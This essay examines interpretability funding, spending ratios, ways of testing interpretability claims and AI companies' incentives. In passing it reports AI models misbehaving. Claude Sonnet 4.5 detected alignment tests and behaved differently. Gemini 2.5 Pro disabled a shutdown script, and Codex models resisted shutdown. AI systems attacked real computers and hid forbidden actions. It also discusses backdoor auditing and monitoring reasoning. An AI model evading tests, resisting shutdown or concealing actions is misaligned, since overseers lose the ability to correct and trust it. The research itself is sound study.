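The largest candidate is capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, much of it on data centres and their chips. In February 2026, *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (Axios, 2026) put their plans for the year at around $650 billion. By the end of April the total was approaching $700 billion, according to *Big tech hyperscalers will spend $700 billion on AI infrastructure this year* (Goldman, 2026). The company plans that Fortune reported in October add up to as much as $740 billion. The increase since February is nearly 50 times the total in the donors' table for the year.

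Capital spending is a poor measure of capabilities research. It includes spending on ordinary cloud services, and many of the AI chips are used to answer customers' questions rather than to train better models. Interpretability researchers also use some of the same data centres. A company pays for a building once and uses it for many years, whereas it pays a researcher's salary every year.

OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, according to the audited accounts described in ProPakistani's *OpenAI Suffered 8x More Losses in 2025* (2026). It spent $7.81 billion in 2024, according to Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, which draws on the same accounts.

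A chart in the trade publication R&D World puts Anthropic's research and development spending at $9.74 billion in the first half of 2026, more than Merck or Eli Lilly spent on ongoing research. Doubling that gives $19.5 billion for the year, which is probably too low given the rise in costs reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The two labs together come to about $38.7 billion. This total mixes two years and leaves out Google DeepMind and every Chinese lab. It also counts some interpretability research as capabilities work, since Anthropic's figure presumably includes its interpretability team.

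The sum of the two denominators would be even less meaningful than either alone, because AI labs rent much of their computing from the big technology companies, and part of the labs' research spending therefore pays for the same data centres.

The next table divides each of these amounts by three measures of what interpretability or safety receives. It uses $700 billion for capital spending. Using the October figure instead would raise the top row by about 6%.

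| Dollars spent for each dollar of: | Interpretability, from headcount ($61m) | The same, plus 1% of Anthropic's computing ($461m) | All the safety giving expected in 2026 ($1.85bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending, four companies ($700bn) | 11,500 | 1,500 | 380 |
| Research at OpenAI and Anthropic ($38.7bn) | 630 | 84 | 21 |

Headcounts give much smaller ratios. Nobody has published a count of capabilities researchers, but a rough minimum for technical staff at the leading labs can be taken from an open letter about the dangers of AI development. According to AInauten's *Experts are warning*, 1,367 researchers and engineers signed it, mainly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. That is about 11 signatories for each of the 122 people in interpretability. The labs must have more technical staff than that, because not everyone signed, but some signatories work on safety.

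Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) contrasts the small number of safety researchers with OpenAI's plan for 8,000 employees. OpenAI would then have 66 employees for each person in interpretability, but the article notes that the company is also hiring salespeople and product managers.

So interpretability can look 11 times or 11,500 times smaller than capabilities work, depending on what is compared, and both ratios are calculated correctly. The claim that the world spends 10,000 times as much on capabilities as on interpretability is about right if it compares technology companies' capital spending with the cost of interpretability staff. It is far off if it compares numbers of people or research budgets at the labs. Anyone who quotes such a ratio should state what it compares and for which year.

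*The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, an open letter asking for more alignment funding, has a similar problem. It puts capabilities spending at 1,000 times alignment spending. If alignment spending is the $1.85 billion in the donors' table, capabilities spending would have to be $1.85 trillion, well over twice the four companies' capital spending. If it is the 2025 total of $566 million, capabilities spending would have to be only $566 billion. Neither calculation includes the labs' spending on their own alignment research, which could well be larger than some of the foundations' budgets.

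### Why a low ratio doesn't prove undersupply

Even a perfectly measured ratio of interpretability spending to capabilities spending wouldn't show whether there is too little interpretability research. In the previous section's example, x million dollars of interpretability research was worth 100 ln(1 + x) million dollars to society, and the best amount to spend was $99 million, regardless of capabilities spending. Suppose y million dollars of capabilities work is worth 10,000 ln(1 + y) million dollars. The best amount to spend on it is then $9,999 million, which is 101 times the best amount for interpretability. If interpretability research were worth only 5 ln(1 + x) million dollars, the best amount to spend on it would be $4 million, and the best ratio would be about 1 to 2,500. A field with $61 million would then have far too much money, even though it would be small compared with capabilities.

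Capabilities spending can still matter indirectly, because more capable models may do more damage when something goes wrong inside them, which makes understanding them more valuable. If this doubled the value of interpretability research, to 200 ln(1 + x), the best amount to spend would rise from $99 million to $199 million. But this is an argument about the benefits of the research, and anyone making it would have to show how large those benefits are.

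In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones considers spending on AI risk as a whole, starting from the roughly $10 million that American policymakers treat as the value of saving one life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger is spread over two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce it could be justified, but only if the spending works well enough.

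Effectiveness has a precise role in Jones's model. A society has some income, which it can consume or spend on reducing a one-time risk of extinction. It should keep spending until the last dollar does as much good by lowering the risk as it would have done as consumption. If s is the share of income spent on safety, this gives

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v

where δ is the risk that remains, v is the value of surviving, measured in years of consumption, and η (eta) is the effectiveness of spending, meaning the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%.

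Suppose the risk is 1% and v is 100, which is close to the value of a life ($10 million) divided by annual GDP per head. Society should then spend about 9% of its income on safety if η is 0.1, about 1% if η is 0.01, and about 0.1% if η is 0.001. Nobody has measured η for AI safety, let alone for interpretability, where it would depend on whether the explanations are right and whether anyone acts on them.

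A forum post about Jones's paper, *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, puts the shortfall at more than three orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1,000. A gap of about that size follows if one treats Jones's figure of 5% of American GDP, roughly $1.5 trillion a year, as a target. A reader replied that charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates charities, can save a life for about $5,000, some 2,000 times less than the value Jones places on a life. A project can therefore be worth its cost and still be a bad choice for a donor who could save more lives with the same money elsewhere. The same reader thought there were strong arguments on the other side, including the value of future generations, which Jones's basic calculation leaves out.

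The recent growth in giving is another reason not to judge the value of an extra dollar by the size of the field, which costs less in a year than a large data centre. The donors' total more than triples between 2025 and 2026, while technical staff grow by about a fifth each year on McAleese's trend. Part of the difference comes from comparing grants already made with plans that may slip. Still, if donations grow anywhere near that fast, there won't be enough new researchers to absorb them. Some of the extra money could buy computing for university groups that have never had much, which might be very productive. But if it mostly raises the salaries of the same few hundred people as employers compete for them, it will produce little extra research.

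## How rigorous understanding is tested

The number of papers a project produces is a poor measure of understanding because interpretability methods nearly always return an answer, even when there is nothing to find. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time tested so many spots in its brain that, by chance, some seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from AI. Probes, sparse autoencoders and methods for finding circuits have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Without a comparison to random networks, a researcher could publish explanations like these as findings.

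Failures also tend to go unpublished. When Kantamneni and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), they noted that few earlier papers had reported the tool failing to help with a practical task. They wrote in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that their own results were "substantially more negative" in the full paper than in a preliminary post.

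Citations measure attention, which an influential mistake can also attract. In 2019, Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image model in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. It became standard evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata calls that interpretation a misreading and says he knows of no other published circuit with the shape it requires. If he is right, the finding's citation count was not evidence of its truth.

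Researchers commonly test an explanation directly in five ways: predicting the effect of an intervention, beating a simple method, recovering a planted mechanism, finding a hidden flaw, and replicating the result.

### Predicting the effect of an intervention

Researchers can test a claim about which parts of a model produce a behaviour by changing some parts and checking whether the output changes as the claim predicts. Anthropic did this when it edited the passage about a reward for even numbers.

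*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark, a standard set of tasks on which anyone can compare interpretability methods. In one task, Mary and John go to the store, John gives an apple to someone, and the model has to supply the name. Suppose a method picks out a circuit, a part of the model thought to perform this task. The researchers run the model on a second sentence that has a different answer, then copy the resulting activity into the model's run on the first sentence, everywhere except the circuit. If the circuit does perform the task, the model should still answer "Mary".

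The score, called faithfulness, is

f = (C − E)/(M − E)

where M is how strongly the whole model prefers the right name to the other answer, C is the same preference when only the circuit is intact, and E is the preference when nothing is. If M is 5, E is 1 and C is 4, the circuit recovers three-quarters of the behaviour. A circuit containing the entire model always scores 1, so Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model up to all of it, and reward methods that score well with small circuits. They keep part of the test data private so that nobody can tune a method to it.

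A second part of the benchmark tests whether a method can find where a model holds a particular piece of information. Researchers change the information at that location and check whether the model's answer changes to match. A method trained on labelled examples did best. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the model's raw neurons, the individual units that the autoencoder is supposed to improve on. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that other teams have since improved on the benchmark's early results, and that combining several circuit-finding methods worked especially well. These gains are useful evidence of progress because the tasks and scoring stayed the same.

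Redundancy is the main reason this test can mislead. Suppose a model has two separate routes to the right name, A and B, and either alone is enough. One researcher keeps only A, finds that the model still works, and publishes A as the explanation. Another does the same with B. Both circuits score nearly perfectly, although each leaves out half of what the model does. A third researcher switches off A, sees no change, and concludes that A does nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as a deeper problem than small samples or careless statistics, because more data of the same type won't settle it. Researchers usually need an intervention that better distinguishes the competing explanations. Here, sending conflicting names down the two routes might show that both are active.

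### Beating a simple method

This test compares an interpretability method with the simplest alternative a competent engineer would try, on a task someone cares about for reasons unrelated to interpretability. The method passes if it does better, or if it does about as well and provides something the alternative can't.

At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran such a test in 2025, after investing heavily in sparse autoencoders. They trained detectors to identify harmful intent in users' requests to Gemma 2, an open-weight model. The training set had 4,046 examples, and the test set had 3,850 from different sources. The test set included jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's safeguards) that were not in the training set. It also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a nasty text in capital letters.

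The researchers expected the sparse autoencoder to do well on the unfamiliar examples. A detector that can use only a few readable features should have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in its training data than an ordinary probe, which can use all of the model's activity at the chosen point.

The probe ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one more than 99.9% of the time, even on the unfamiliar set. A detector using a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training examples. With about 20 features, it fitted them but did clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar examples. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap between single-feature detectors and the probe.

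This is partly because the autoencoder loses information. The researchers trained another probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activity, and this probe also did worse on unfamiliar requests. But they couldn't tell whether the autoencoder had missed a concept that the model uses or whether the model has no single concept of harmful intent. The team afterwards made sparse autoencoders a lower priority, citing its own results and similar ones elsewhere.

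*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness in steering, which means changing a model's internal activity so that a chosen concept appears in its answers. The study used 500 concepts at each of four places in two Gemma models. Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge fluently but ignores the instruction gets zero. Asking the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning, which is further training on examples. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at steering or at detecting concepts.

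How well sparse autoencoders steer a model depends partly on how researchers choose the features. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched features to the tags that people put on posts in online forums, such as "baseball", kept the 50 best matches in each batch, and set the steering strength separately for each feature. With these changes, sparse autoencoders came close to a lightweight form of fine-tuning, though they still did worse than simply asking the model. These results cover only the best-matched features, and someone who needs a particular concept may find that no feature matches it well.

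Jørgensen and Hansen add that the comparison with a plain request can seem unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions. This matters little to a user who only wants baseball in the answer, but more to a researcher who wants to know what the model represents internally, which prompting cannot show.

Before these tests appeared, most people working on sparse autoencoders judged them by how accurately they rebuild a model's activity from few features. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an autoencoder with unlimited features could rebuild all of that activity perfectly without explaining any of it, by assigning a separate feature to every pattern. They trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs and scored them on eight measures. One measure tests whether an edit can make a model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer that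 Parisians speak French.

Better scores on the usual measures didn't reliably mean better scores on the practical ones. The Matryoshka design did slightly worse than others on the usual measures but was clearly the best at separating concepts. A funder who paid for better reconstruction would probably have passed over it. Simpler methods beat every autoencoder on several of the tasks.

A comparison with a simple method is informative only if the simple method is well tuned, and researchers who want their own tool to win have little reason to tune it. The comparison can also be unfair to a tool meant to find things nobody thought to look for, which a probe can't do. Smith and colleagues made one such discovery when an autoencoder feature for question marks separated their harmless examples from their harmful ones, revealing that only the harmless set contained questions. They fixed the data,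 which presumably improved the probe. Even this advantage is uncertain, because Kantamneni and colleagues, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, could find such flaws about as well with simpler tools.

### Recovering a planted mechanism

Nobody knows the correct explanation of how a real model works, so researchers can test a method by building a model or dataset with a known structure and checking how much of it the method recovers. Mueller and colleagues trained a small model to solve the Mary and John task with a circuit they had specified in advance, so they could check each connection a method proposed.

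*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four leading autoencoder designs on artificial data made from known features. Three of the four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the true features, so an autoencoder can reconstruct data well while missing most of the features that produced it.

Planted tests are limited because the people who build them decide what a mechanism looks like. A method may do well because the artificial features are tidy in exactly the way its designers assumed, or do badly because real features are easier to find than artificial ones. Even so, failure on a simple planted case counts against a method.

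Testing an interpretability method on a model with nothing to find is as informative as testing it on one with a planted answer. A researcher can scramble a model's weights, run the same analysis on the scrambled copy, and see whether the explanation disappears. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this as a routine check and shows that it can take little compute. Some versions need only a single run of the model and no retraining. If the real model scores higher than all of 20 scrambled copies, the probability of that happening by luck is at most 1 in 21, just under the 5% that scientists conventionally accept.

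According to the same paper, researchers should state how uncertain an explanation is and how well the best available explanation fits. If several incompatible explanations fit equally well, they should report them all. The paper exempts exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses. That exemption seems right, but it gives researchers an incentive to call their work exploratory.

### Finding a hidden flaw, and repeating the work

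A blind test is closer to what a safety team would need in practice. One group trains a model to have a flaw, such as a hidden trigger that sets off bad behaviour, and a second group that doesn't know the flaw uses interpretability tools to try to identify it within a set time. A third group should attempt the same search without those tools, to show whether they helped. In one such exercise at Anthropic, an ordinary search by meaning was a good alternative to a sparse autoencoder.

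Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that examining single neurons helps an auditor find behaviours trained into a model. Their method compares each neuron in the altered model with the same neuron in the original. An outside auditor often has no original to compare with, so the result may overstate how well the method would work on a commercial model. Auditors in these exercises also usually know there is something to find. Including a few models with no flaw would show how often they raise a false alarm.

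Replication tests whether other researchers get the same result when they repeat the work. In 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and two other organisations, replicated and extended a method for tracing circuits in language models. The method worked for several teams, which is encouraging, but the replication was not fully independent because Anthropic had developed the method and its researchers took part.

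A replication can also repeat an error, because the same faulty analysis of the same model will give the same faulty answer. A stronger replication changes something that shouldn't matter, like the sample of text or the random numbers used to start training, and checks whether the explanation still holds. Circuits often fail this test, according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*.

Testing whether researchers understand a model's behavior can take a lot of work. Anthropic estimated in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025) that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of tens of words. At three hours each, checking 100 prompts would take one researcher about two months. Most academic careers offer little reward for such work.

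### The dispute over single neurons

In late 2026, researchers still disagreed about which parts of a model they should try to explain. If single neurons are mostly understandable after all, much of the field has spent years developing unnecessary methods for translating them into something easier to understand.

Each neuron has two "poles", the positive and negative sides of its activity. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, estimates that in the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain mysterious. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could make sense of about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the improvement to better tools and changes in how developers design models.

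The figure depends heavily on what counts as one job. One neuron in Cammarata's essay began by detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Cammarata sees this as a single job that grew, but a stricter judge might count two or three. The figure also depends on how much weight one gives to weak activity. Cammarata acknowledges both problems and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

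Goodfire followed it in November with a more formal study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026). AI agents wrote short descriptions of neurons in a larger Qwen model, and the researchers applied several of the tests above to the descriptions. A judge model that saw only a description distinguished text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced it with activity simulated from its description, they reversed 73% of the damage that a replacement could repair. The 73% is more impressive because it comes from an intervention, while random text is an easy comparison. The description "Colorado" is enough to distinguish a passage about Denver from a recipe, even if the neuron also responds to Utah.

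In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), a project in Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output instead of what activates it. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This broadly agrees with Cammarata but measures something different. It would miss a neuron that contributes unrelated concepts in different cases, because that neuron never contributes both at once.

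Arora, Wu and colleagues had already found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that circuits need no more neurons than autoencoder features, and Mueller and colleagues' benchmark had shown no advantage for the features.

The strongest objection so far concerns the size of explanations. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity in the part of the model they examined, and prediction error rose by only 2.9%. This suggests the model relies mainly on a few neurons at any moment. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open-weight models, with the same limit on the error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. An explanation with 286,000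 parts is of little use to a person, even if each part is readable.

inneratom-ai also points out that Tigges and colleagues left one always-active part of the model out of the cut. Including it raises the share of neurons kept from about 8% to about 18%. The group, which publishes under a pseudonym, hasn't yet tested the claim that 90% of neuron poles have one main job, and Goodfire had not replied in the comments on the post. Another critic, testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, observes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the findings apply to their unpublished designs.

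Shone and Dunlap found that neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, the simple methods that also beat sparse autoencoders. The dispute is a reason for funders to be careful about paying for large collections of any kind of feature, since researchers may prefer different ones within a year or two.

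### Whether the field earns its keep

Some critics think better tests will only confirm that the money was wasted. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that years of effort had produced little usable insight. They doubt that a person could ever grasp an accurate account of how a huge model's parts produce its behaviour, because any account short enough to understand would leave out too much. They would rather study patterns across the whole network, as meteorologists study weather systems without following each molecule of air.

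*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) replies to arguments like these, though not to Hendrycks and Hiscott by name. Potts works at Stanford and helped to write AxBench, so this defence comes from someone who has published unfavourable results about the field's favourite tool. On complexity, Potts points out that biologists haven't given up on understanding living things, and that neural networks should be easier to understand because people built them and can inspect every part. This is a decent reason to keep trying, but it doesn't answer the worry that a correct explanation might be too long to use.

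Potts has a better answer to the complaint that interpretability never improves anything. In 2013 two researchers built a record-setting classifier using a new way to see what an image model responds to. Later work on how language models copy earlier text led to better designs for another type of model. However, Potts also counts informal analysis of how networks behave as interpretability. That definition is so broad that almost any good engineering counts as evidence for the field, so it does little to help a donor choose between projects.

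On safety, Potts largely agrees with the critics. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit or a feature to find or fix it. In August 2025, Potts still could not cite a safety success for interpretability.

Interpretability helped trace Claude's stray Russian and Olmo 3's harmful compliance to particular training examples. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested for removing hazardous knowledge from a model seem to hide it instead, and analyzing neurons helped show how. None of these findings prevented a disaster, and judging their value would require knowing how quickly a team without interpretability tools would have found the same thing. Still, they weaken the claim that the returns on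 interpretability research are close to zero.

Low average returns would not settle whether to fund more work. If most past spending went to sparse autoencoders that perform worse than a probe, the average return is poor, but new money could fund something else. Smith and colleagues concluded roughly this. They thought the field had overinvested in one technique, but they still wanted to understand what goes on inside models.

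### When producing research is cheaper than checking it

AI systems are changing the balance between having ideas and testing them. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues described AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. All ten failures were measurable, so the agents could see how each attempt scored and try again.

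Many research questions have no such score, so somebody has to judge which proposals are worth pursuing. Baig, Joren and Benton tested how well models do this the same month with TASTE, a benchmark of 92 pairs of safety proposals. The best model agreed with experts about which proposal was better 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. If the model judged each pair once, it matched the experts on about 55 pairs. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in 25, and picking the best of several models makes a lucky score more likely. When Sarah Wang reran the benchmark in November, two newer models scored near chance and a third scored below it.

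Checking becomes more valuable when agents propose many more explanations but a smaller share of them are correct. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that human researchers propose 100 explanations, 30 of them correct, and a test passes 80% of correct explanations and 10% of wrong ones. It passes 24 correct explanations and 7 wrong ones, so about three-quarters of the explanations that pass are correct. If agents propose 1,000 explanations, 50 of them correct, the same test passes 40 correct ones and 95 wrong ones, so about 70% of those that pass are wrong.

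The agents have found 40 correct explanations instead of 24, but 95 wrong ones have also passed the test. Doubling the number of proposals at the same quality would double both figures and leave the proportion of correct explanations unchanged. A stricter test that passes 1% of wrong explanations instead of 10% would cut the 95 errors to about 10, and four-fifths of the surviving explanations would then be correct.

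## What AI companies and investors pay for

Companies can have commercial reasons to pay for interpretability. In his 2025 essay, Amodei urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into it. He added that Anthropic planned to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability, and that competitors who didn't want this should invest too. If Amodei is right, competition alone will bring money into the field, and donors can spend theirs elsewhere.

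### The teams inside the companies

Anthropic has the largest in-house interpretability team, with about 40 people in 2025 by McAleese's count, and it publishes much of what it learns. Its *Research* page lists 35 interpretability posts, about 15% of the total for its seven research areas. The team also shares results too small for a paper in *Circuits Updates*, and in the June edition (2026) it asks readers to treat the notes like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. No customer pays for these notes. They probably help Anthropic recruit researchers and earn their respect, and a company gets those benefits only if it publishes.

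Neel Nanda, whom the podcast host Robert Wiblin calls one of the founding figures of mechanistic interpretability, leads Google DeepMind's team. The size of OpenAI's effort is harder to estimate, because McAleese classified its 15 safety researchers under language models. OpenAI also does basic research. In November 2025, its researchers described small language models they had trained with most weights held at zero, so that people could trace the remaining connections. It's hard to see what product this work would improve in the near term.

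### Goodfire and its price

Goodfire's fundraising is the clearest sign that investors expect to make money from interpretability. The company raised $7 million in August 2024, $50 million in April 2025 and $150 million in February 2026, when investors valued it at $1.25 billion. Anthropic is one of its backers. The three rounds total $207 million, more than three times the rough estimate of $61 million for employing the whole field's staff for a year. But Goodfire will spend the money over several years, some of it on sales.

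In November 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI had explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, at least four times its February valuation. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, took part in the talks. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, he was particularly interested in Nick Cammarata's work. Mowshowitz relays that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable some other way.

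A buyer who wants a return of 10% a year would pay $5 billion for Goodfire only if they expected it to bring in, or save, about $500 million a year. That is roughly eight times the estimated annual cost of everyone working in the field. So OpenAI's leaders apparently thought a company could keep a large share of the benefit from at least some interpretability work.

However, the $5 billion takeover price would have gone to Goodfire's shareholders and wouldn't necessarily have funded any new research. Part of the price may also have reflected how few people have these skills, or the advantage of owning a team that competitors could otherwise hire. Other developers could have lost access to Goodfire's services.

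### What the buyers want

The most urgent demand comes from companies whose models have done something alarming, as OpenAI's had around the time of its talks with Goodfire. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators then need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its situation led to the decision, and they may not be able to learn this from a log of its actions.

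A developer would rather catch the problem during training, before it becomes an incident. That is the main purpose of Goodfire's agreement with OpenAI, under which its researchers use Goodfire's software to analyse the models' internals. In the study of Olmo 3, Goodfire traced harmful compliance to particular training examples and tested fixes that, according to Ai2, kept the model's broader improvements. Developers have an obvious reason to pay for such fixes, which could correct one harmful behaviour without losing the other benefits of an expensive stage of training.

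Demand for this kind of monitoring may be growing because the cheap alternative developers have relied on, reading a model's written reasoning, is getting worse. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, companies will have to look at models' internal activity to see some of what they can now read in the written reasoning.

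Regulated industries such as mortgage lending were central to Amodei's argument, but so far they provide less evidence of demand. The Japanese online retailer Rakuten worked with Goodfire to detect personal information in customers' messages. Sparse autoencoders seemed to help, a rare good result for them as classifiers, although Google DeepMind's researchers point out that other methods beat them when the data were only in English. The tool flags personal information but doesn't explain decisions, such as why a lender rejected a borrower.

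Scientific customers, by contrast, want discoveries. A model trained on biological data may have learned a pattern that no biologist knows about, and interpretability could reveal it. Goodfire studied a model built by the company Prima Mente and reported early in 2026 that the lengths of DNA fragments in blood might help detect Alzheimer's disease. A drug or diagnostics company can often turn a finding like that into a product, so it captures much of the value. Researchers probably learn very little from such a finding about why chatbots misbehave, unless the method also works on chatbots.

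### Two teams change direction

Most of these buyers want an answer about one model. Economic theory predicts that companies will neglect methods and general findings that anyone could use. Two of the three big in-house teams have recently moved away from the most general goal, explaining a whole network.

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced its change of approach in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It had been pursuing "ambitious reverse-engineering", which means explaining almost completely how a network computes its answers. It now chooses a problem that affects whether very capable AI turns out well and looks for a measurable version of it in today's models, which it calls a proxy task. Then it tries the simplest methods first. It aims to drop exploratory ideas that don't show promise within two weeks.

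One reason was disappointment with sparse autoencoders. The team had spent much of 2024 on them, and their errors showed no sign of going away. Also, when a researcher disables part of a network, other parts often compensate, which makes the results harder to interpret. Today's models also work through long tasks and use outside tools, so a complete explanation would have to cover far more than how a model predicts the next word.

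The team also saw new opportunities. Models had begun to show behaviours that earlier ones didn't, such as recognising a safety test and acting differently because of it. Researchers had also become better at deliberately training such behaviours into models, so that they could study them already knowing what they should find.

Google DeepMind's main example comes from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour on the existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at detecting when it was being tested, and chose the most ethical action to pass. Lindsey's five-person group compared the model's activity on a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction that represented being tested. When they subtracted this direction from the model's activity, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than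 this simple comparison.

The group could repair a broken measurement even though it had a very incomplete idea of how Claude recognised a test. The direction may also have contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case the edit would have caused the behaviour it seemed to reveal. Google DeepMind's researchers don't think that happened here, but say it needs checking.

Some of the new work doesn't look inside the model. In one experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was given a series of maths problems and told that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. They didn't go on to study its internals because that would have taken more work. That was sensible,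 but a funder who pays for practical results should expect some of the money to go to work that isn't interpretability in the usual sense.

Anthropic's change came a year later. On 3 December 2026 Lindsey said that the interpretability team had historically focused on fully understanding networks by breaking them into readable components. Over the past year it had put more effort into research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now wants to catch harmful intentions that a model doesn't state, and to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

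Lindsey's stated reasons have more to do with Anthropic's needs than with failure. The company has incidents to investigate, worries that it will soon learn less from what its models write, and wants to predict how training will change their behaviour. The team is keeping some basic science, including work on how models think and how they generalise from their training. It is also trying to describe a model's thinking at other levels of abstraction, which might be more useful than a list of millions of components.

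### Commercial pressure or disappointing science

A cynic would say both teams now do what their employers need. Google DeepMind's researchers raise this suspicion in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* and reject it, saying they have a lot of autonomy and genuinely think this is the best approach. Outsiders can't check that, and the company may hire researchers whose interests match its own.

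Some evidence supports them. People outside the AI companies, including the safety researchers Buck Shlegeris and Stephen Casper, had argued for something similar. Before the announcement, Nanda had also told Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead because the technical and practical barriers were too great. The team's favourite example also made a product look worse, whereas a company that cared only about sales would rather report 0% misbehaviour than 8%.

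Commercial pressure is probably not the only reason researchers have moved away from ambitious work, since Goodfire pursues it despite having investors to satisfy. The company employs Cammarata and has published some of the boldest recent claims about how much of a network people can understand. Altman's interest suggests that such claims can attract a buyer. The science doesn't seem to have simply failed either, because researchers everywhere would then be giving up on it. The Google DeepMind team's impression is that most people in the field still prefer basic research driven by curiosity, although the team finds it hard to tell how many work on reverse-engineering.

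The two explanations are harder to separate at Anthropic, because the company's own incidents created much of the new demand. Lindsey says the team needs to explain the causes of misalignment clearly to the public. Doing so helps everyone who uses AI, but it also helps Anthropic after one of its models has attacked someone's computers. Judging from the record, I think both explanations apply, with slow progress lowering the expected value of complete explanations and incidents raising the value of partial ones.

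A grant could revive a promising line of research that companies left because they couldn't capture its benefits. But if they left because the research wasn't working, a grant might just pay for more unsuccessful work.

Practical targets can also distort the research that remains. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that interpretability methods require extra resources but must beat methods that use only a model's outputs. The work that survives is whatever performed better, whether or not it improved anyone's understanding of the model. The essay gives natural language autoencoders as an example of failing on both counts, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a given statement, and the statement may be invented. It concludes that researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving the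 metric.

That choice seems too stark, because a proxy task can itself test understanding. For instance, finding the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a model from acting deceptively requires a correct idea of what caused the deception. But the essay is right that a bad target will select for the wrong work. In an example from Google DeepMind's researchers, a lie detector that detects only when a model openly writes that it should lie would do very well on an easy benchmark but miss strategic deception.

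### Who may publish what from inside OpenAI

Even a well-funded company can't study a competitor's model properly. After Google DeepMind's work on shutdown, the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown when given the clearer instruction. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind could only speculate about why, because OpenAI's models are closed.

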